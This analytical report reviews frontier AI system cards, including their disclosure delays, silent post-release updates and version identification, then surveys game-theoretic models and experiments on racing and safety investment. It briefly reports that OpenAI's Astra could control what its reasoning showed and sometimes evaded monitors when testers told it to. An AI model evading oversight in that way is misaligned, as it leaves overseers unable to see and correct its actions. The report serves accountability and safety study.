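OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, the day it released the model. The card covers the training data, the precautions OpenAI took when its own staff used Astra, and tests of how Astra handles harmful requests, users under 18, images, jailbreaks and prompt injection (hidden instructions in a web page or file meant to take over an agent).

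OpenAI reports some unfavorable findings. It found that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that Astra sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the company's monitors. OpenAI also mentions the cost of a mitigation, which is rare. It now monitors every task in which Astra uses tools, "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

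Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages. About 119 assess whether the model behaves as intended, 56 cover its abilities and 34 cover its possible welfare. The chapter that matters most to ordinary chatbot users covers harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias in 18 pages.

Anthropic discloses in the system card's summary that the model had become worse in some ways at responding to people who talk about suicide and self-harm. It says that changes to the system prompt on claude.ai "largely dealt with" the problem, and that it is working on a training fix for future models. Few readers will get through the details, and even *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary devoted to the card, acknowledges skipping parts of it.

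Google released a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, according to the commentator thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. In the safety report, Google discloses that it cannot rule out that Argon, without mitigations, is approaching Google's thresholds for serious help with cyberattacks and with biological weapons. In the model card, Google reports that the red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds" without giving the margin.

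### Who checks the results

The companies mostly check their own work. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, although METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other organisations tested particular risks. OpenAI worked on prompt injection for Astra with Gray Swan, a firm that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Google's manual red-teamers "sit outside of the model development team", according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card, but that does not mean they are outside Google. Google DeepMind (2025) has also named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as outside experts who tested its models, including Gemini 3.

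Outside evaluators usually can't confirm much of a system card. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that companies often let them send prompts and read the answers but not examine the model's internal workings. Evaluators also tend to get little technical information and have days rather than weeks for testing. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 includes a review of its whole alignment assessment, but Claude, Anthropic's own model, did that review.

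System cards sometimes contain mistakes. OpenAI misconfigured a test of health advice and corrected Astra's scores 19 days after the release. Anthropic described alignment risk as "low" in its summary but "very low" in the body, and took 16 days to change the summary. Any careful reader could have spotted Anthropic's inconsistency, but an outsider would have struggled to find OpenAI's error. Both companies recorded the corrections in a public change log.

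### How to read a claim about a mitigation

A safety score applies to the version of a model that was tested, which may not be the one customers use. Anthropic writes that it tested the final version of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 unless it says otherwise. The biological weapons tests were an exception. Expert red-teamers and trial participants used an earlier version without the usual refusals, as is normal in tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic expected the two versions to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities but did not compare them directly.

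Safety scores also depend on whether the safeguards were on during testing. OpenAI tested Astra on difficult harmful requests without the classifiers and other system-level safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT, so the product should be safer than those scores suggest. It tested replies to teenagers with the teen protections on, so those scores already reflect the protections and are not directly comparable with the first set.

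Testing a model with its safeguards off is a stricter check for harmful answers, but it doesn't measure how often the filters block harmless requests. Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" for its model on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias. Vals AI had nearly all its requests on biology and cybersecurity refused, but this is compatible with Anthropic's report because the refusals came mainly from the new filters rather than the model's training.

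OpenAI built one of its jailbreak tests from prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, so, as OpenAI itself points out, those models were bound to score worse than Astra. Half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes Astra's own score more believable but doesn't make the comparison with earlier models fairer. The scores for older models may also come from later versions than the ones OpenAI launched.

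A small rise in a resistance rate near 100% can mean a large drop in failures. OpenAI reports that resistance to one kind of prompt injection rose from 96.23% in the older model to 99.79% in Astra, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of about 18. A persistent attacker still has a fair chance. If each attack had an independent chance of success at those rates, an attacker who made 100 attempts would get through at least once about 98% of the time against the older model and 19% of the time against Astra.

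Google's cards are harder to use for comparisons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card gives automated safety scores only as changes from another model's scores. A rise of two percentage points in unsafe answers could mean a change from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 22%. In the Gemini 3.8 Flash card, Google warned that it had improved its tests, so the results were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. For Argon, according to thezvi, Google sometimes chose Gemini 3.8 Flash for comparison and sometimes Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. This was clearest for sycophancy.

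### Late and missing cards in 2025

OpenAI had published GPT-4o's card 87 days after launch, and in 2025 late cards became common.

| Product | Launch in 2025 | Card | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2 | February 25 | Limited release at first |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | "Experimental" model |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None | "Not a frontier model" |
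| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | No public reason |

Deep Research is a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI first released it to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan and said it would publish the system card when it opened the tool to the cheaper Plus plan, which it did. This delay is easier to defend than the others because fewer people had the tool, but they used it for more than three weeks before OpenAI published the evidence behind its safeguards.

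Google's delay attracted more criticism because the company had committed at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to disclosing its models' capabilities and limitations and being open about its risk assessments. It told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that model cards for the new Gemini were "forthcoming", but a week later it had still published none.

Google said it had not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model was still experimental. But people on the free tier were already using it, as Android Police's *Google Gemini's frenzied AI releases seem to sideline AI safety reports* pointed out. Google also used the label inconsistently. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) called the model a "Preview", and a later edition, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, renamed the same version "Experimental (03-25)". The label also couldn't explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google did not class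 as experimental, had no card either. Google's index dates that card April 15, about ten weeks after the model became generally available.

Competition seems to have played some part. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, agreed in a TechCrunch interview that the pace of releases was part of keeping up with rivals. Google said it had finished safety and adversarial testing before the release. If so, the company saved time on writing up its results rather than on the tests, but customers could not check. When the card appeared, an AI governance expert told Fortune that it was meagre and worrying. Critics made similar complaints about Meta's card for Llama 4.

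OpenAI said it published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it was not a frontier model. That reason makes some sense for the most extreme risks, since a model weaker than o3 is unlikely to be the first to help someone build a weapon. The reason makes much less sense for everyday faults. The GPT-4o update that flattered users came out the same month as GPT-4.1 and was not a frontier model either. OpenAI first offered GPT-4.1 only to developers, but added it to ChatGPT in May, still without a system card.

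xAI had the longest gap of the four. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company wrote that it was committed to evaluating its models and putting safeguards in place "because our models push the frontier". By then the public had been using Grok 4 for six weeks.

### Faster cards in 2026

The leading companies now publish system cards more promptly. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and OpenAI's card for Astra both came out on launch day, and OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.6 while the model was still in a limited preview. Google has also become more prompt. It released Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 2, according to The Next Web's *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (2026), and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index gives the same date for the card. Meta now publishes a separate safety report for its Muse Spark model. New legal duties may explain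 part of the change.

Google still tends to wait before publishing cards for restricted models. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 for vetted security experts only, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The card is dated October 13 in the index, around the time Argon became widely available. Two weeks later, Google gave selected experts Gemini 4 Carbon, as Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported. The index has no card for Carbon, although its newest entry is from November 5. Fewer people need the information during a staged release, but Google's early testers still have less of it than the partners who tried GPT-5.6.

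Cards published on time can also lack detail. Gemini 3.8 Flash was Google's third Flash model in six weeks. For the second, 3.7, Google referred readers to the 3.6 card for the known limitations, permitted uses, safety policies and evaluation method. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also relies on earlier work, basing part of its case for low risk on Opus 5 being no more capable overall than Fable 5. Reusing earlier work saves time and is sensible if the models are similar, but an error in one assessment can carry over to the next.

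### The Silent Updates study

A system card published on launch day describes the product as it was that day. In *Silent Updates* (August 2026), Abraham and Bucknall examined whether an outsider could tell if the card still applied later. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, on 29 questions about version names, release notes, safety tests and the retirement of old models.

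The companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI got the most points, with 23, followed by Cohere with 22, Anthropic with 20 and Google with 18. xAI and DeepSeek each got 15, and Meta came last with 8. Two questions did not apply to Cohere, which has no comparable consumer chatbot, so its percentage score was slightly higher than OpenAI's.

| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
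| Keeps public release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes safety test results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of different versions | 6 of 9 |
| Flags safety-related changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version it tested | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider confirm that this version is the one in use | 0 of 9 |
| States which exact version runs its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

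OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for systems it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers who use the API can choose a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't identify which dated version produced the scores. Anthropic was the only company to name the version it tested, and Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit. Some of its figures for dangerous abilities were the highest from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. Even when a company names the exact version, no public mechanism confirms that the model, system prompt and filters in use match the ones tested.

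Developers can also replace a model without changing its name. DeepSeek used the label "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. A safety test of deepseek-chat from the start of that period would be weak evidence of how safe the model was at the end.

Technology for identifying model versions more reliably already exists. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from its files. The code changes if the files do, so a tester who records it can later check whether the version is the same. The researchers conclude that the gap reflects what companies choose to expose rather than a basic technical obstacle, though a chatbot that draws on several models, filters and search tools would be harder to label than a single set of files.

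One person did all the scoring. A co-author then audited the more than 270 entries of evidence and checked whether each score followed from them, but did not score the companies independently. Another rater might have judged some borderline questions differently. In one case, the paper gives two counts, three and four, for the companies that document changes in the behaviour of existing versions. The finding that no company offers outside confirmation is more reliable, because the researchers searched specifically for a counterexample and found none. Meta's low score is less certain, because its API was partly closed to outsiders during the study.

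The scores measure what companies disclose, not how they act. A company with a low score may still change its safeguards rarely and carefully. The study also does not estimate the number of silent updates, because nobody outside the companies can count them.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, looked more broadly at what developers disclose, including their training data, computing and the effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Greater secrecy does not explain the whole fall, because the researchers had also changed some of the questions and added companies. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the index also found that disclosure after release was one of the weakest areas.

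### What changes after release

Changes to a filter, a system prompt or the routing of conversations between models can take effect within hours, and the company can keep the same product name and system card.

Anthropic was fairly open about Fable 5, but the model's system card gives an outdated picture of its filters. The company revised the card when it made the hidden safeguard on AI development visible. However, it described July's stricter cybersecurity classifier and August's narrower biology filter in blog posts, and the card's change log ends on June 25.

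Anthropic disclosed these updates, but a reader needs several documents to reconstruct them. The fix for conversations about self-harm is more fragile because Anthropic made it largely through the system prompt on claude.ai. An app that uses the same model through the API doesn't automatically get the fix, and a later edit to the prompt could weaken it. Anthropic publishes its main claude.ai prompts, so outsiders could notice a deleted instruction, but they would still have to test whether the chatbot's behaviour had changed.

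Changes to routing, which determines which model answers a message, are harder to track. If OpenAI made ChatGPT's router less sensitive to signs of distress, perhaps to save computing power, every model involved would still match its system card. Claude's apps notify users of a switch to an Opus model, but none of the nine companies in the Silent Updates study discloses routing in its API responses.

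Release notes fill few of these gaps. Abraham and Bucknall found that companies record launches and price changes in detail but record changes in model behaviour much less consistently. Of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot, only Mistral included chatbot updates in its notes for developers. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, but outsiders can't check whether it has kept that promise without knowing how many updates it made.

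Abraham and Bucknall propose a rule that would require companies to log every change to a system prompt, classifier or router within a fixed period, and to repeat their safety tests if the system's abilities or refusals changed by more than a set amount. They offer their thresholds only as examples. A strict version could produce many trivial entries, and companies might tune their systems so that changes measured on the regulator's questions stay just under the thresholds.

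### What the documents can prove

A system card is good evidence of what a company knew. Anthropic cannot later claim it didn't know that Fable 5 handled some conversations about self-harm worse than earlier models did, and OpenAI cannot claim it didn't know that Astra could evade its monitors. If either problem leads to serious harm, the card will probably be among the first documents a court sees.

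System cards and release notes are much weaker evidence about the mitigations a company left out than about those it adopted. Companies list the safeguards they have, but they seldom disclose which others managers considered and rejected, how many days testers had, or who asked for more time. The public learned from newspapers that GPT-4o's tests had been compressed into a week. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines cards and safety reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and concludes that when the link from test to safety claim to mitigation breaks, readers get "only partial traceability to the decision record".

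Readers can sometimes find an omission by comparing results, as with the fine-tuning test missing from OpenAI's report on o3-mini. But a missing result can mean that the company skipped the test, ran it and kept the result private, or replaced it with a better test. OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests from the Astra card and explained that recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. Without that explanation, readers might reasonably have suspected that Astra had done badly.

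Gemini 2.5 Pro's late card shows that Google broke its disclosure schedule, but neither a late card nor a missing one shows that a company skipped a safeguard. Even a thorough card published on launch day does not show that the filters it describes are still running three months later.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Companies argue that full disclosure would help people defeat their safeguards. This is clearly true of some details. Someone who knew a classifier's exact rules and threshold could rewrite a request until it passed. Charnock and colleagues, who want outside evaluators to have much more access, accept that information about classifiers and ways around them could help attackers if it leaked.

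The argument that disclosure helps attackers is much weaker for most of the missing information. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how many days testers had, which version they tested, or how often a filter blocks harmless questions. A hash that identifies a model doesn't reveal how to jailbreak it. Announcements about filters are a harder case, since a note that a company has relaxed its biology filter shows attackers where to try next. But Anthropic has published several such notes, with percentages, and described the subjects involved only in general terms.

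Companies also keep secrets from each other. thezvi attributes the vague description of Argon's mitigations to trade secrets. Six of the nine companies in the Silent Updates study restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, or forbid competitive uses broadly enough to discourage it. These terms mainly deter researchers and rivals, since attackers are breaking the rules anyway. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

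Outsiders can check the sensitive details without the company making them public. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving them to vetted evaluators under confidentiality agreements, with temporary accounts, records of which files they open and, where necessary, a reading room on the company's premises. Other industries already work this way. This would address most of the concern about attackers and much of the concern about rivals, although an evaluator who works for several companies might carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues also concede that longer outside reviews take up staff time and can interfere with release schedules, and a company trying to launch before a rival will find the delays hardest to accept.

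## How competition changes the incentive to invest in safety

Economists use a simple game to explain why two companies that both prefer careful testing can still both launch too early. Neither company wants to wait while the other launches.

### A game about launching early

Suppose companies A and B each have a chatbot nearly ready. Each must decide whether to test for four more weeks or launch now. The table gives invented profits, with A's listed first.

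| | B tests | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A launches now | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between testing a chatbot for safety before release and launching it untested. If B tests, A earns 3 by testing and 4 by launching. If B launches, A earns 1 by testing and 2 by launching. A earns more by launching whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore launch and earn 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had tested. Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears that this prisoner's dilemma will lead companies to drop their classifiers.

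Now suppose that launching early carries an expected penalty of 1.5. If B tests, A earns 3 by testing and 2.5 by launching early. If B launches early, A earns 1 by testing and 0.5 by launching early. A earns more by testing in both cases, and the same is true of B, so both companies test.

Any expected penalty above 1 would be enough to deter an early launch, because launching early gains a company exactly 1 in either case. A 10% chance of losing 15, for example, is an expected loss of 1.5. Losing customers can have the same effect as a court penalty.

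Companies also launch chatbots repeatedly, which gives them another reason not to launch early. Suppose both companies keep testing until one launches early, and after that both always launch early. The company that launches early first gains 1 once and loses 1 at every later launch. It does better to keep testing if it values profit from the next launch at least half as much as profit from this one. But this incentive depends on each company being able to see whether the other tested, and system cards seldom include the number of days testers had.

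The outcome depends on how the payoffs rank. If most customers were willing to wait four weeks, a company that launched alone might earn less than 3, and two companies that trusted each other would both test. The game also leaves out harm to outsiders, which companies have too little reason to prevent even without rivals.

### Conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies may already have too little incentive to develop AI responsibly, and that competition may turn this into a collective action problem, where each company's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off. The paper identifies five conditions that make cooperation more likely, each of which corresponds to a change in the launch game.

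| Condition | What it means in the launch game |
|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the other to test |
| Shared upside | Both testing pays more than 3 |
| Low exposure | Testing alone pays more than 1 |
| Low advantage | Launching alone pays less than 4 |
| Shared downside | Both launching pays less than 2 |

In the original game, launching has a higher payoff even when a company is certain its rival will test, so trust alone doesn't change the company's choice. Trust matters once the advantage of launching alone is small enough. If the payoff for launching alone were 2.5 and the other payoffs stayed the same, each company would do better to test as long as it thought the other was at least two-thirds likely to test. A promise to test is therefore more useful when customers are slow to switch, because a company then gains less by launching alone.

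Askell and colleagues leave open whether the problem will occur. They think it may depend on how many organisations develop AI, what kinds of systems they build and whether governments take part.

### Racing to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with much higher stakes, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

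A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is higher, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. The calculation is short when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

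*s* × *e* / μ = 1 / *n*, or *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If this is more than 1, teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and *e* is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

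Halving the enmity would reduce the 60% to 20%. Knowing each other's capabilities increases the danger because a team that knows it is barely ahead cuts its safety to stay in front. When everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the next team divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader takes full precautions only if its lead is at least *e*.

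Adding teams does not always increase the danger. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The model fits chatbots only loosely. It has one race with one winner, whereas chatbot companies release new versions every few months and customers can switch back. It also assumes that the winning team loses everything in a disaster, so a team with no rivals would take full precautions, and any lapse in the model must result from competition. A real monopolist could still neglect harms to other people.

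### When competition raises spending on safety

Competition can also make companies spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Extra safety training makes such accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

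The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. It then bargains with each firm over fees, and the firms decide how much safety training to add and how much to sell. In equilibrium, each firm adds at least as much safety training as would maximise the industry's total profit, and generally more. This is because a firm whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Those lost sales reduce the rivals' profits, so if the firms could agree on a level of safety training, they would choose a lower one.

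More competitors do not necessarily bring more safety. Suppose that the firms' products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), that doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents, and that the provider contributes little. If two competing firms would each choose a safety level of 100, Tsoy's formulas imply that five would each choose about 83. Industry profit would be highest at a level of about 87 with two firms and 54 with five. With five firms, competition raises safety further above the level that maximises industry profit, but each firm sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents.

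A model provider may spend too little on safety because its safety work benefits every firm that uses the model, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through the higher fees it negotiates. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more safety work, but they negotiate separately and so don't make that payment.

OpenAI and Google are providers, but they also sell chatbots under their own names. They are in much the same position as Tsoy's travel agencies when a mistake annoys or embarrasses their own customers, and competition could make them more careful about such mistakes. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the result depends on accidents costing the firm money. The people whose pictures Grok altered were mostly not xAI's customers for that service, so without a lawsuit or a fine, xAI had little of this incentive to prevent the harm.

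### A prize for speed and a shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates two reasons companies may move too fast. In the main version of the model, three labs divide their computing power between serving customers, safety, and research on more capable AI. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and the earlier a lab finishes, the better its odds. A lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all are level.

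The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs racing each other take 18 months to get there, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three had to follow the same pace, set to maximise their joint value, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

Part of the difference comes from the prize, and the rest comes from a shared hazard, since each lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds for the group. Gan estimated the prize's share by removing one effect and then the other. The estimate depends on the order of removal because the two effects multiply each other.

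| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Prize's share if removed first | Prize's share if removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

If there were no prize for speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If the prize stayed but each lab took into account all the danger that its own speed adds, the chance would fall to 33%. If only one lab slowed to the coordinated pace, its rivals would slow only partly, and the chance would fall to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of what the common rule achieves.

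These percentages are illustrations, because Gan assumed the main inputs instead of estimating them from company data. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5% to 10%, but the model cannot reproduce the racing speed it is supposed to explain if the danger is below about 12%. The model also fixes the share of computing that goes to safety, so it shows why a lab might hurry but not whether it would drop a filter or a test.

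Race models give different results on whether secrecy makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a race in which firms can keep changing speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the pacing strategy it examines, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can support and waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. Gan, Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in a race of this kind, presumably because a leader that waits needs to know whether its rival has caught up.

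The models' results differ largely because Armstrong's teams choose once, whereas firms in the newer model can respond to each other. The newer assumption is closer to the chatbot market, which suggests that companies would gain more from being able to check one another's progress than from keeping their own secret.

### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Each participant represented a company and competed against one other person.

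In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

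The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

In a race of the expected length, nine rounds, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe would average about 61 points each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. In the two riskier groups, both players would do much better if both always chose safe. But a player in the 90% group who chose unsafe once against a rival who always chose safe would win outright and average about 99 points.

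Participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the others. Neither of the main preregistered predictions held up. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and people who preferred riskier gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose the unsafe option.

The clearest pattern in a further, exploratory analysis was that players tended to copy their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival's previous choice had been unsafe. A player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe after a rival's safe choice would therefore have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because in the preregistered type of analysis, the estimate for players who had just chosen safe was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

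The paper takes its title from the finding that participants who fell behind also chose unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (*p* = 0.048). The effect was not statistically significant without an adjustment for each player's first move (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafe again.

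The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show that having a competitor made people less careful. It can still suggest how people react to a competitor's moves.

Chatbot companies differ from these players in ways that could make them more or less cautious. A company has lawyers, a board and a reputation, and it can spend weeks on a decision that the players had two minutes to make. But unsafe players risked only their own winnings, while a company can pass much of the harm to others. Companies also often can't see whether a rival has cut its tests, so they may react to rumours. The finding that people copy a rival's risky behaviour is the most likely to apply to companies, but it still needs to be studied in real ones.

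Language models would be poor substitutes for human participants in such a study. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier models in the same race and found that the models followed more extreme policies than people did.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety through a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is feasible and market-like forces then push others to copy it. He distinguishes this from racing to build safe AI before someone else builds an unsafe version. Rivals can adopt safety techniques once a company publishes them. Recruits, and sometimes customers and the media, can also make a rival look bad for lacking a practice.

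In the launch game, for example, if customers or recruits gave a company an extra 1.5 for testing, testing would earn it 4.5 instead of 3 against a rival that tested, and 2.5 instead of 1 against one that launched. Both companies would then test, as they would under a penalty of the same size.

Amodei says that rivals respond to what recruits tell them "almost without fail", but he gives no figures, and as Anthropic's chief executive he has an interest in people believing this. He also concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". In January he had written that some companies still didn't use classifiers like those Anthropic runs to help prevent its models from being used for biological weapons, although Anthropic had published its method a year earlier. If rivals readily copied good practices, more of them should have adopted this one.

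There is some evidence that safety attracts recruits. The State of AI, citing a Wall Street Journal interview, describes a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, the researcher soon resigned, warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives". The researcher told the Journal that safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that a reputation for safety can help a company hire researchers and that competition can help drive them away.

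Business customers seem the most likely to pay for safety. They provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and more than 1,000 of them spend over $1 million a year, according to PitchBook (2026). An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* argues that a serious failure by an AI agent could damage "enterprise trust" and that safety is central to Anthropic's brand. If so, one such failure could put a lot of revenue at risk.

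None of this shows that businesses choose Anthropic because it is safer, since they may think Claude writes better code. Businesses also have more reason to pay for some kinds of safety than for others. A bank has good reason to want an agent that doesn't delete its files or leak its customers' data. But it gains nothing directly from a filter that stops a stranger from designing a pathogen, and it is worse off when that filter blocks its own staff.

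Most of the evidence suggests that consumers give companies little incentive to invest in safety. Grok's downloads rose during the scandal over its image editor, and users who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o liked it. Customers can punish a company only for faults they notice, and they rarely learn that it has skipped a test. Concern for reputation is therefore most likely to prevent failures that are public, embarrassing and easy to trace to one company. It does much less to discourage companies from shortening a test when doing so probably won't lead to visible harm.

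### Code reds, launch dates and staff accounts

Many experts believe that competition is dangerous. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, if organisations took no additional measures. With practical mitigations in place, they put the chance below 10%. These are opinions about what competition might lead to, and they don't measure which safety measures any company has left out.

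The best evidence about companies comes from their own messages. Google declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in 2022, and OpenAI did the same over its rivals in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3, released the month before, had beaten its models on several benchmarks. OpenAI ranks emergencies as yellow, orange and red, and ChatGPT had already been at orange. Jacobs (2025), in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's memo. Altman told staff to improve the chatbot's speed, reliability and personalisation, encouraged temporary transfers between teams and set up a daily call for those in charge.

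To free up staff, OpenAI delayed advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and agents for health and shopping. The delayed projects named in the published accounts are all commercial products, and none of the accounts mentions a cut to safety testing. Competition evidently made OpenAI reassign staff quickly, but it also made the company postpone some launches, including advertising, which was meant to bring in money.

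One of the memo's aims concerns a safety mitigation, because Altman wanted ChatGPT to handle a wider range of questions and refuse fewer. OpenAI could do this by answering dangerous requests or by wrongly refusing fewer harmless ones, as its safe-completion training was designed to do. The order shows that refusals had become a competitive problem for OpenAI. Only comparing the model's answers before and after the order could show whether the company solved it by making ChatGPT less safe.

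OpenAI faced financial pressure as well as competition. It was losing money and had promised more than $1 trillion to its computing suppliers, according to Castanet's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares 'code red' to improve ChatGPT*. With such large commitments, it would have been in a hurry to attract paying users even without a serious competitor.

Launch dates are weaker evidence than memos. AI companies seem to time announcements to upstage one another, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o, but they announce so much that many launches will fall close together by chance. If a company had three rivals, each with 12 notable launches or events a year on random dates, about half of its own launches would come within three days of a rival's.

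A release date can also have nothing to do with rivals. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim cites reports that the White House held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026 partly to finish building the government's own system for testing models. Someone who knew only the release date could easily have mistaken it for a response to another company.

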